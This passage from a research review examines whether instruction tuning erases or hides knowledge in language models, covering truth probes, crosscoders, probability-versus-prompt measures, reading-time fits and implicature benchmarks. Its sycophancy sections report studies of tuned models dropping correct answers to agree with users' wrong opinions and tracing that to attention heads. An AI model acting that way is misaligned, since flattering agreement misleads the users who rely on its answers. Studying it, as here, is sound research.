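It is less clear whether the direction represents truth in general. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) learned a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from simple statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10, it classified almost all true negated statements as false and almost all false ones as true. Around layer 12, which Du and colleagues used for Llama, a signal for truth and a signal that reverses under negation were about equally strong. Few of Du and colleagues' test statements contained negation, so the direction that remained after tuning may partly represent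 whether a subject and an object belong together. This matters little for stored knowledge, because the model has to retain links such as the one between Paris and France.

A more important limitation is that these statements are simple. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions failed when the model had to work out intermediate results, for example to check how many of five cities are in Germany. A direction that works for single facts is little evidence of whether tuning preserves the ability to combine facts.

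Judging someone else's statement also differs from answering honestly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect cases in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.74 on the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, on the tuned versions. Tuning can therefore preserve the direction for simple facts and still change how it relates to the model's own answers.

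A tuned model that agrees with a user's wrong opinion often still has the correct answer available. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, the user's opinion starts to influence the final token position of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at around layer 12, but the model does not settle on an answer until layer 17. The researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. When they replaced the output of four attention heads with what those heads produce when no opinion is given, agreement with the wrong opinion fell from 100% to 13.5%. This is good evidence of a change in the model's output rather than its stored knowledge. Seven of the ten heads that carry the opinion most strongly were already among the top ten in the base model, so tuning seems mostly to have amplified an existing mechanism.

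Du and colleagues also found that tuning changed the representation of refusal much more than that of truth.

### Entropy neurons and confidence

Tuned models are often more confident than their base versions, as the drop in GPT-4's calibration suggests. Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons could be responsible. These neurons sit in the last feedforward block and have large output weights, but their output mostly goes in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output also enlarges the final state, so the normalization step scales the whole state down. This shrinks all the logits together and barely affects which token ranks highest.

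Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the model is less confident.

To find these neurons, the researchers took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten whose direct effect on the logits varied least from token to token. Each base model shared eight to ten of these neurons with its tuned version. For the shared neurons, a measure combining weight size with the variation in logit effect differed between the two versions by an average of less than 1% of its usual value in four of the five pairs, and by about 2% in Llama-2-7B.

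Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but they compared only weights. Their comparison rules out a large change in which neurons act as entropy neurons or how these connect to the output. However, a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly earlier layers activate it, so tuning could make the model more confident by making the same neurons less active. Measuring their activity on the same prompts in both models would test this.

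### Features learned from both models at once

Patching and truth directions test properties that researchers choose in advance. A crosscoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the internal states of both models. It represents a pair of states, one from each model reading the same text, as

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

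apart from a constant. The number $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in that text and is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature. Only a few features are active at a time. If a feature's base direction has a length of nearly zero, it appears to exist only in the tuned model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that features that seem exclusive to the chat model often exist in the base model too. The usual training method penalizes long directions, so it can shrink a base direction to zero even when the base model has a weaker version of the feature. It can also miss that the base model represents the same thing through a combination of other features. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive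 to the chat model failed a check for these errors. A different method, which keeps only the strongest features and doesn't penalize long directions, largely avoided the problem.

The features that passed mostly concern how to respond. One activates when a user states something false, and others relate to the limits of the model's knowledge, missing information and different reasons for refusing. About 40% activate mainly on chat template markers. These findings fit the view that tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge, since recognizing a false claim requires some knowledge of the facts.

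They are weak evidence that the facts survived. Minder and colleagues focused on features exclusive to the chat model, but erased knowledge would be more likely to show up among features exclusive to the base model. They also studied only one middle layer of a small model. Over full responses, the information the dictionary missed accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the information it captured. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that tuning has repurposed.

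### Facts that are present but out of reach

Two models could process a fact in exactly the same places and still differ in how well they recall it when asked an ordinary question. Du and colleagues' statements name both Paris and France, so they test whether a model recognizes the fact, not whether it can produce it.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what three tuned models encode internally and what they express in their outputs. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and spouses, and added the correct answer if the model hadn't produced it. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than the output probabilities were, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even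 though it appeared in none of the model's 1,000 samples. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show whether tuning created the gap.

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compare a base model with its tuned version on a task that requires listing every correct answer to a question. The base model scored 0.68 with a text-completion prompt, and the tuned version scored 0.57 through its chat interface. Khalil and Mourad attribute the gap to the weights rather than the prompting, but I would treat that explanation as provisional because the prompt formats differed. The effect of tuning may also depend on the model family. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tests what models do when a prompt contradicts a memorized fact. In those tests, post-training generally made Qwen3 models rely less on memory and Ministral-3 models rely on it more.

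A better test of erasure would start with facts that a base model can produce and its tuned version can't. Researchers could insert the base model's states into the tuned model at successive layers while it answers a question about one of these facts. If the tuned model answers correctly with a state taken before the base model has retrieved the answer, the tuned model's later layers must still store the fact. If only later states work, the answer may have come from the base model.

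## Judging plausible sentences by probability and by prompt

Patching requires access to a model's internal states at every layer, but a much simpler comparison needs only the model's output. Researchers read the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, then prompt it with a question about the same sentence. The two results often disagree, so the choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to have the relevant knowledge, and whether tuning appears to have helped or harmed the model.

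### From reading probabilities to asking questions

A model that has learned English agreement should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Researchers can test this by reading the probabilities of the two words directly, or by asking the model which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the second method metalinguistic prompting. It is harder for the model, which has to interpret the question and report its prediction as well as make it. If a model did this perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

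Hu and Levy compared the direct measure with three prompts, each further removed from ordinary prediction. One of their sentence pairs ends in "The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview":

| Measure | What the model reads before "arrow" or "interview" |
|---|---|
| Direct | "The archer released the" |
| Simple question | A question about which of the two words comes next, then "The archer released the" |
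| Instruction | The same request, phrased as an order to a writing assistant |
| Complex question | "The archer released the", then the question, then "Answer:" |

A model can still succeed after the simple question by just continuing the sentence, but not after the complex question, because the sentence is no longer next to the answer.

The tasks moved progressively further from word prediction. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two possible last words, judged whether a single sentence was good English, and chose the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5 and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

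Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. There were scattered exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best after an instruction. The further a prompt or task was from next-word prediction, the more weakly the preferences from prompting correlated with those from direct measurement. Models that beat chance also did better when the prompt included both sentences of a pair than when it included only one.

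Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. They compare the gap to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They also report an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time doesn't help it correct a slip the way it helps a person. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because reasoning models do use extra time to correct their mistakes.

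A failure of this kind looks more like lost access to knowledge than erased knowledge, although a base model may never have had that access. The experiment can't show what tuning contributes, because it didn't test any model in both its base and tuned versions. It also used no worked examples, which might have narrowed the gap.

### One sentence pair, measured both ways

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared base and tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. Their sentence pairs test knowledge of everyday events. Swapping the roles makes the sentence impossible in some pairs ("The laptop bought the teacher") and only unlikely in others ("The boy tutored the nanny"). A third set changes the object, so that an actor wins a battle instead of an award. People had rated each sentence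 for how plausible or typical the event was. A pair counted as correct if the plausible sentence got the higher score, whether from people or from a model.

To see how the direct measure works, take "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reversal. The numbers below are invented log probabilities for each word given the words before it, leaving out the opening "The", which is the same in both:

| Sentence | First noun | "tutored" | "the" | Last noun | Total |
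|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nanny tutored the boy | −9.5 | −9.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −23.5 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | −6.0 | −10.5 | −1.6 | −8.4 | −26.5 |

The plausible sentence has a log probability 3.0 higher, which makes it about 20 times as probable. The opening favours the implausible sentence by 3.5, because more sentences begin with "The boy" than with "The nanny", but the remaining words favour the plausible one by 6.5. If tuning made common openings more probable and widened the gap at the first noun to 7, the implausible sentence would score 0.5 higher, even though the model would continue each opening exactly as before.

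For the prompted measure, the model is given both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which is more plausible. Suppose that with the nanny sentence first, the model gives "1" a probability of 70% and "2" 20%. With the order reversed, it gives "1" 60% and "2" 30%. It picks the first sentence both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Hu and Levy averaged over both orders to cancel this bias. Here the log odds in favour of the nanny sentence are 1.25 and −0.69, which average 0.28. The model therefore has a slight preference for the plausible sentence, which its bias towards answering "1" nearly hides.

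### Opposite verdicts on the same model

Using log probabilities, Kauf and colleagues found that the models got these percentages of pairs right, with the base version first and the tuned version second:

| Sentence pairs | People | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible role swaps | 100 | 95 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 93 / 93 |
| Unlikely role swaps | 95 | 82 / 73 | 79 / 74 | 71 / 71 |
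| Unlikely objects | 99 | 91 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 |

Only three of the nine differences between versions were statistically significant: Mistral's drop from 82% to 73%, Falcon's from 97% to 94%, and Mistral's small gain on unlikely objects. Tuning therefore left most scores about the same and made the probabilities clearly less human-like in one or two cases.

Much of the loss came from active rather than passive sentences. Knowledge of who tutors whom should not depend on grammatical voice, so this suggests a cause other than lost knowledge. A stronger preference for sentences that open with common nouns could produce this pattern if the nouns for the people acting tend to be rarer than the nouns for the people acted on, but the study didn't test this.

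Prompts without examples were much less reliable. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with all four prompts, both before and after tuning. Mistral was the exception. On unlikely role swaps, the tuned model scored 84% when the prompt asked for a choice between two sentences, compared with 63% for the base model. Measured by log probability, however, tuning lowered Mistral's accuracy from 82% to 73%. Tuning seems unlikely to have erased Mistral's knowledge of events, since the tuned model's answers to this prompt were more accurate than even the base model's log probabilities. Yet the tuned model fell to 50%, which is chance, when the prompt defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no.

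The direct measure also depends on which words researchers score. In one story from a further experiment, "The girl had a little beak" followed either an irrelevant sentence or one saying that the girl had dressed up as a canary. All six models gave the key word (here, "beak") a higher probability after the relevant sentence in at least 90% of the stories. When the whole sentence was scored, the figure was between 76% and 84%. Once an odd word has appeared, a model gives the following words a high probability in either context, which dilutes the difference. Tuning lowered the single-word score in all three model families, most in Mistral (from 97% to 90%), but had no consistent effect on the whole-sentence score.

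### Surprisal and reading times

Psychologists also use these probabilities to study how people read. The surprisal of a word is

$$h(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to spend longer reading words with higher surprisal. If tuning makes models more human-like, a tuned model's surprisal should predict reading times better than its base version's.

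Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested this with 26 models, seven of them tuned. One set of reading times came from eye tracking and the other from readers who moved through a text word by word at their own pace. To score a model, the researchers fitted two regressions. One predicts the reading time of a word from its length and frequency, and from the length, frequency and surprisal of each of the two words before it. The other adds the surprisal of the word itself. The score is the average improvement per word:

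$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[\log p_{\text{with surprisal}}(\mathrm{RT}_t) - \log p_{\text{without}}(\mathrm{RT}_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{RT}_t$ is the reading time of word $t$. A high score means that a word's own surprisal explains variation in reading times that the other factors don't.

Comparing each tuned model with its base version gave mixed results. All five open models fitted the self-paced reading data better after tuning, but both GPT-3.5 models fitted it worse than GPT-3 did. Three of the five open models fitted the eye-tracking data better after tuning.

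The evidence against tuning is less direct. Among base models, those that predict text better usually fit reading times worse, probably because they anticipate words that surprise human readers. The open models became worse at predicting ordinary text after tuning, so by this pattern they should have fitted reading times considerably better. Their fit improved less than that or not at all. In 32 of 34 comparisons, which also included measures of the model's overall uncertainty, a tuned model fitted reading times worse than one would expect of a base model that predicts text equally well. The 34 comparisons involve only seven tuned models and two sets of readers, so they overlap heavily and are weaker evidence than 34 independent comparisons would be.

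Kuribayashi and colleagues offer two explanations. Tuning data may distort the statistics that a model learned from natural text, or tuning may push a model to anticipate answers that no single reader would know. They also suspect that RLHF does more damage than supervised tuning, because Falcon's supervised models did relatively well. Their own results support this only weakly, because the Llama 2 models, which had RLHF, improved on the self-paced data, and a supervised version of GPT-3.5 got worse on both sets.

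Asking the models to rank the words of a sentence by how much effort they take to read worked even less well. The rankings correlated with real reading times at −0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal.

### What newer models show

Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to sentences no longer always gives better results than prompting it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when measured by direct probability, but larger ones did better when prompted.

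Both measures were accurate, but they agreed only a little more often than by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25. If two measures are each right 90% of the time, a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on about 87% of the pairs, compared with 82% if their errors were unrelated.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start. The answers did not predict the model's own probabilities any better. A large model's correct answer therefore seems to draw on knowledge partly separate from whatever makes the correct sentence more probable, and tuning could improve the answers without improving the probabilities, or the reverse.

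Some human judgments don't show up in the probability of a single word. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) repeated Kauf and colleagues' basic check on base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four models ranked every plausible sentence above its implausible counterpart, although the set of sentences was small.

In a harder case, people who have learned that Mary is a surprising person find it easier to read that she dug a hole with a fork than with a shovel, at least by the end of the sentence. "Shovel" remained more probable in every model tested, although the tuned versions of the two models raised the probability of "fork" more than their base versions did. GPT-5 and two Qwen3 models showed the human pattern when asked to reason and then rate how well the word fitted.

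Liu and colleagues argue convincingly that a surprising person might dig with many different odd tools, so the probability is spread across them and none becomes likelier than "shovel". A reader can expect something odd without predicting a fork. Prompting also went wrong when only the grammar suggested a surprise, as in "What she was digging the hole with was a fork". In 88% of the reasoning summaries for such sentences, the models concluded that the fork didn't fit.

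Tuning can also make prompted answers better or worse while the relevant information stays in the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. In every model, simple classifiers could determine almost perfectly from the internal states whether negated statements were true. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. When models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less accurate on average, even though classifiers could separate the texts well. Some models systematically gave the opposite of the correct answer.

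Research on reading times has mostly moved on to other questions. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes that word frequency alone may explain much of the effect of surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a finding that predictions from a model's middle layers fit reading times better than its final output. It seems to be an open question whether tuning still worsens the fit to reading times in current models. The closest recent evidence is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which found that post-trained models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families gave people's responses in psychology experiments a lower probability than base models did.

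### How probability can mislead

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people rarely have reason to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people seldom talk about several moons. Comparing sentences that carry nearly the same message addresses this problem. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of such pairs, but no probability threshold came close to separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. Critics such as Evelina Leivada reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a pair differs from people.

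The remedy isn't available for plausibility, because the two sentences are meant to differ in message. The measure reflects how often people write about an event, which isn't the same as how often it happens. Kauf and colleagues point out that people tend to mention what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows.

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC", which split the probability of a single idea. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses a question whose correct option is "whirlpool bath". Suppose a model gives that option 10%, the wrong option "puddle" 12%, and other names for a whirlpool bath, such as "hot tub", 30%. The right idea gets 40% in total, but the model's answer is marked wrong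 because "puddle" has a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

Probability on answers outside the listed options can change the result only if it exceeds the gap between the top two options. If a model gives 60% to "puddle" and 30% to "whirlpool bath", the remaining 10% is too small to close the 30-point gap. Holtzman and colleagues' correction adjusts each option for how probable it would be in that kind of task without the particular question.

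Tuning makes this problem worse because it changes which wordings a model prefers. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared ten essays from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with ten from the tuned version. Em dashes fell from about one in 2,000 words to none. A change in style that affects both options equally cancels out in the log odds. But if tuning teaches a model to write "hot tub" instead of "whirlpool bath", the score for "whirlpool bath" falls even though the model has forgotten nothing. Testing several wordings of each option would help to distinguish a change in preferred wording from a loss of knowledge.

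### What users receive

Chatbot users don't see a model's log odds. If a model gives the nanny sentence 20 times the probability of its reversal but its response to a user rates both as equally plausible, the stored preference doesn't help that user. Prompted answers are the right measure of how well a product works, and for many commercial models they are the only measure available. OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

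Some questions also can't be expressed well in terms of probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) makes this point about how people interpret pronouns and other references, and found that most models behaved most like people when asked a yes-or-no question. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models scored higher when prompted than when judged by probability on tests of whether "some" implies "not all".

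Many prompted tests still don't measure the answers users receive, because they compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" immediately after the question. A tuned model might begin with a polite phrase or some reasoning and reach a different answer. Song and colleagues added "My answer is" to their prompts to reduce this mismatch, but a current reasoning model would normally write much more before answering.

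## Understanding indirect answers

People often answer a yes-or-no question without saying either word. For example, if Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he replies, "I have to work," she takes this as a no. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan et al., 2022) used exchanges like this one to test whether language models can work out the implied answer, or implicature. Some kinds of tuned model did much better than base models, but later studies make it less clear how much of the difference comes from tuning.

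### A test with two possible answers

Ruis and colleagues turned each exchange into two statements. Both report what Esther and Juan said, but one ends "which means no" and the other ends "which means yes". A model passes if it gives the correct statement the higher probability. The statements differ only in the last word, so the score depends on the log odds of "no" against "yes".

The test set has 600 exchanges from a public collection, including ambiguous ones that an earlier version of the test had left out. Five people answered each exchange and on average chose the intended answer 86.2% of the time. The researchers put every exchange into six templates, three written as ordinary sentences and three laid out like a form, with labels such as "question" and "meaning". They also tested the models with up to 30 solved examples in the prompt.

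They sorted the models into four groups: base models, models tuned on dialogue, models tuned on many tasks with one instruction per dataset, and models tuned with a separate instruction for every example. These are the average percentages for some of them:

| Model | Training | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Base | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere | Base | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
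| BlenderBot | Dialogue | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Flan-T5 | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere-command | One instruction per example | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | One instruction per example | 70.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

BlenderBot's result counts against the idea that tuning improves pragmatics simply because the data is conversational. However, BlenderBot has only 2.7 billion parameters, so its small size may explain the result.

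GPT-4's scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. OpenAI didn't provide the model's probabilities, so GPT-4 had to write "yes" or "no", and every prompt included an instruction to do so. Writing the right word is a stricter requirement than ranking two words correctly, but the explicit instruction makes the task easier.

### What the examples contribute

Five examples raised GPT-3's score by 11 points and text-davinci-002's by 9. The examples could have taught the models something about implicature, or only shown them what kind of answer to give. To find out which, Ruis and colleagues repeated the test on two tuned models, labeling the examples at random so that about half had the wrong answer. Accuracy didn't fall, so the examples seem mainly to have clarified the format.

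Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a model's log odds of "no" against "yes" are −0.5 after "I have to work", which means no, and −2.5 after "Is the pope Catholic?", which means yes. The model favors "yes" both times and gets one of the two right, which is no better than guessing, even though it clearly distinguishes the replies. If a few examples make "no" more probable in general and add 1.5 to both numbers, the log odds become 1.0 and −1.0. Both answers are then right, although the model has learned nothing new about what the replies mean.

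GPT-3 probably improved for the same reason, although the researchers didn't run the random-label check on a base model. If so, it had scored poorly partly because it failed to access understanding it already had.

With examples, the gap between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 shrank only from 12.9 points to 10.9. The gap between the two Cohere models grew, from 1.7 points with no examples to 10.3 with five. The tuned Cohere model may have had a general bias towards one of the two words, which hid the effect of tuning when no examples were given.

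The Cohere pair is the best evidence in the study that tuning helps, because Ruis and colleagues say that instruction tuning is the only difference between the two models. The OpenAI comparison is much weaker because OpenAI hadn't published text-davinci-002's size or training method, so the model's advantage over GPT-3 might come partly from other changes.

Even a ten-point gap between a base model and its tuned version doesn't show that tuning created an ability, because five examples may not bring out everything the base model can do. Asking for written reasoning can also bring out ability, and it raised GPT-4 to 86.5%, about the human average. One exchange that models kept getting wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 missed this in all six templates without reasoning, but got it right in five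 with reasoning. Reasoning didn't help the two families of base models tested. These models may have lacked the ability or just been bad at using a chain of thought.

### Newer base models

Yu and colleagues reran the test without examples on base models released in 2024 and 2025. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 75.5%, above both GPT-3's 57.7% and the 70.6% that text-davinci-002 had scored without examples. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 1/300 of GPT-3's parameters, scored 63.8%. Therefore, not all base models perform poorly on this test.

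Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better pretraining, which is the obvious explanation. Some of the exchanges may also have been in the pretraining data, since they had been public for years, and instruction data in midtraining could account for part of the improvement. The rerun shows that base models have improved, but not how much tuning still adds, because it didn't include the tuned versions of these models.

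### Explaining a speaker's choice of words

A model that guesses on a yes-or-no test is right half the time, and a correct answer reveals little about how the model understood the reply. Yu and colleagues therefore built AltPrag, which asks for a written explanation. Each item has a short scene, an opening line and two replies with roughly the same content. In one scene, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The two replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. For the second reply, a good explanation would mention the sarcasm and the playful tone it sets.

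GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers then checked all 1,298 items and unanimously approved 650. Swapping the order of the replies doubled this set to 1,300 items. The researchers used the URIAL prompt for both base and tuned models.

The average grade that GPT-4.1 gave the models' explanations generally rose from base to SFT to DPO. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model and picked the better one. This table gives the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won:

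| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 90 | 89 |

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is the only model whose base version beat its SFT version. This may not be due to chance, because SFT also helped the larger Llama model less than the smaller one. A strong base model with a good prompt might already write explanations about as good as the demonstrations in the tuning data, so imitating them would help little. Preference training doesn't have this limit, since it rewards the better of two responses rather than copying a fixed one. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation, but no experiment tested it.

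### Better understanding or better style?

The DPO models' advantage is large, but part of it may come from style. Preference training teaches models to write full, smooth explanations like GPT-4o's references, and GPT-4.1 could score them higher for the resemblance.

The published examples show how small the differences between answers can be. In one, a boy asks whether carrying a flashlight keeps alligators from attacking and is told that alligators have their own mind and aren't that predictable. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B's explanation was that the speaker was uncertain or wanted to avoid a definite claim. The SFT version's was that the speaker was uncertain and wanted to encourage caution. GPT-4.1 chose the SFT version because the reference mentioned caution, but a real speaker could have meant either.

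In another example, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder. The base version of OLMo 2 7B mistakenly wrote that the reply "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now" doesn't clearly offer to move the ladder. The SFT version avoided this mistake only because it didn't discuss that reply.

Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge content rather than format, and they left unusable answers out of the average scores, which if anything favours the base models. They also had two trained annotators rate 150 explanations and choose between the two explanations in each of 150 pairs. The human ratings correlated with GPT-4.1's at about 0.85 for base and SFT models and 0.65 for DPO models. For the pairs, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.73.

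This makes it unlikely that the DPO models' advantage is just a quirk of GPT-4.1. It doesn't rule out an effect of style, because polished writing can impress human raters too. Rewriting every explanation in the same style and at the same length before judging it would be a better test. Agreement on winners was lowest in comparisons between base and SFT models, so the narrow 57–43 result for OLMo 2 32B is less reliable than the others. All the tuned models in the study also came from one organization, the Allen Institute for AI, so the pattern may partly reflect its tuning data.

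### Chat tuning and model size

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of style. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) groups 28,000 of them into 14 tasks. Ten tasks cover implied meaning, including sarcasm and figures of speech, and the other four cover what a speaker takes for granted and what words refer to. The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes, with either zero or three examples. The models chose answers either by letter or by the probability they assigned to each option's text.

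Their main finding is that chat tuning helps small models most and that large base models are competitive with their chat versions. The detailed results go further. Taking each model's best score on each task and averaging over the 14 tasks gives:

| Size of Llama 2 | Base | Chat | Tasks where chat is ahead | Tasks where base is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 60.1% | 64.4% | 9 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 64.8% | 67.2% | 9 | 3 |
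| 70 billion | 75.3% | 72.3% | 3 | 10 |

The remaining tasks are ties, so the base model was somewhat better overall at the largest size. However, the 70-billion-parameter chat model still scored higher than the base model, 73.9% against 63.2%, on the task closest to the one about Esther and Juan, which asks whether an indirect answer means yes, no or something in between.

Some of the benefit for small models probably comes from learning to answer multiple-choice questions. On the same task, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 10.9%, worse than guessing, when it had to choose among five letters without examples. When the researchers used the probability of each option's text instead, all six Llama 2 models scored 48.0%, which suggests they gave the same answer every time. Neither figure is good evidence of whether the small base model understood the replies.

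Examples helped the large base model more than its chat version. In one task, the model must identify what a word stands for, such as "robes" for judges in a sentence where the robes hand out a historic judgement. Three examples raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's score from 72.9% to 85.4%, but raised the chat version's score only from 69.2% to 74.2%.

Misleading hints also hurt the chat model more than the base model. Without a hint or examples, both interpreted about 92% of figurative sentences correctly. When the prompt included a hint that discussed the wrong meaning, accuracy fell to 76.8% for the base model and 63.8% for the chat model. Tuning may make a model rely more on the prompt, even when it can already interpret the sentence correctly. This would resemble how some tuned models agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

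Training on the test material can easily be mistaken for pragmatic ability. Flan-T5 scored 85.3% on the task with indirect answers, far higher than any Llama 2 model, but its tuning data included the collection of questions used for that task. It scored 67.0% on the new questions about words like "robes", and had scored close to 60% on Ruis and colleagues' test.

### Training on implied meaning directly

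If tuning on general instructions helps only some models, training directly on implied meaning might help more. According to later papers, a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found that preference training improved pragmatic reasoning more than supervised training did, with little harm to other abilities. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing a model the reasoning also helps. They trained three small models on indirect answers, giving either just a "yes" or "no" label or a short explanation followed by the label. For example, someone who answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes, because the answer to the second question is obviously yes.

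GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations. The incorrect ones for DPO came from 50 templates by a linguist. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before training | SFT, labels only | DPO, labels only | SFT with reasoning | DPO with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
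| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 84.2 |

When the training data contained only labels, DPO beat supervised training in every model, as Wu and colleagues had found. Adding reasoning to the data helped supervised training much more than it helped DPO, and the best version of Gemma matched a Llama 3.1 70B that had not received this training. Whether preference training is the better method therefore depends on whether the data includes reasoning.

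The transfer to other pragmatic tasks was smaller than the F1 scores suggest. After supervised training with reasoning, Gemma's F1 on PUB's questions about speakers' assumptions rose from 17 to 44. But its accuracy averaged across answer categories rose only from 51% to 58%, and giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Before this training, the model apparently did almost that, which would explain much of the F1 gain. On questions like the one about robes, F1 rose from 16 to 69, but the model had started near chance, so part of this gain could also be due to the answer format. Training with labels alone lowered that score to 4, which suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers to questions with four options.

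The gains were 1.6 points or less on two tests of figurative language where the untrained model already gave sensible answers. Gemma also improved from 61 to 76 on Ruis and colleagues' test, but the task was not new to it, since the training data included new replies to questions from the same test.

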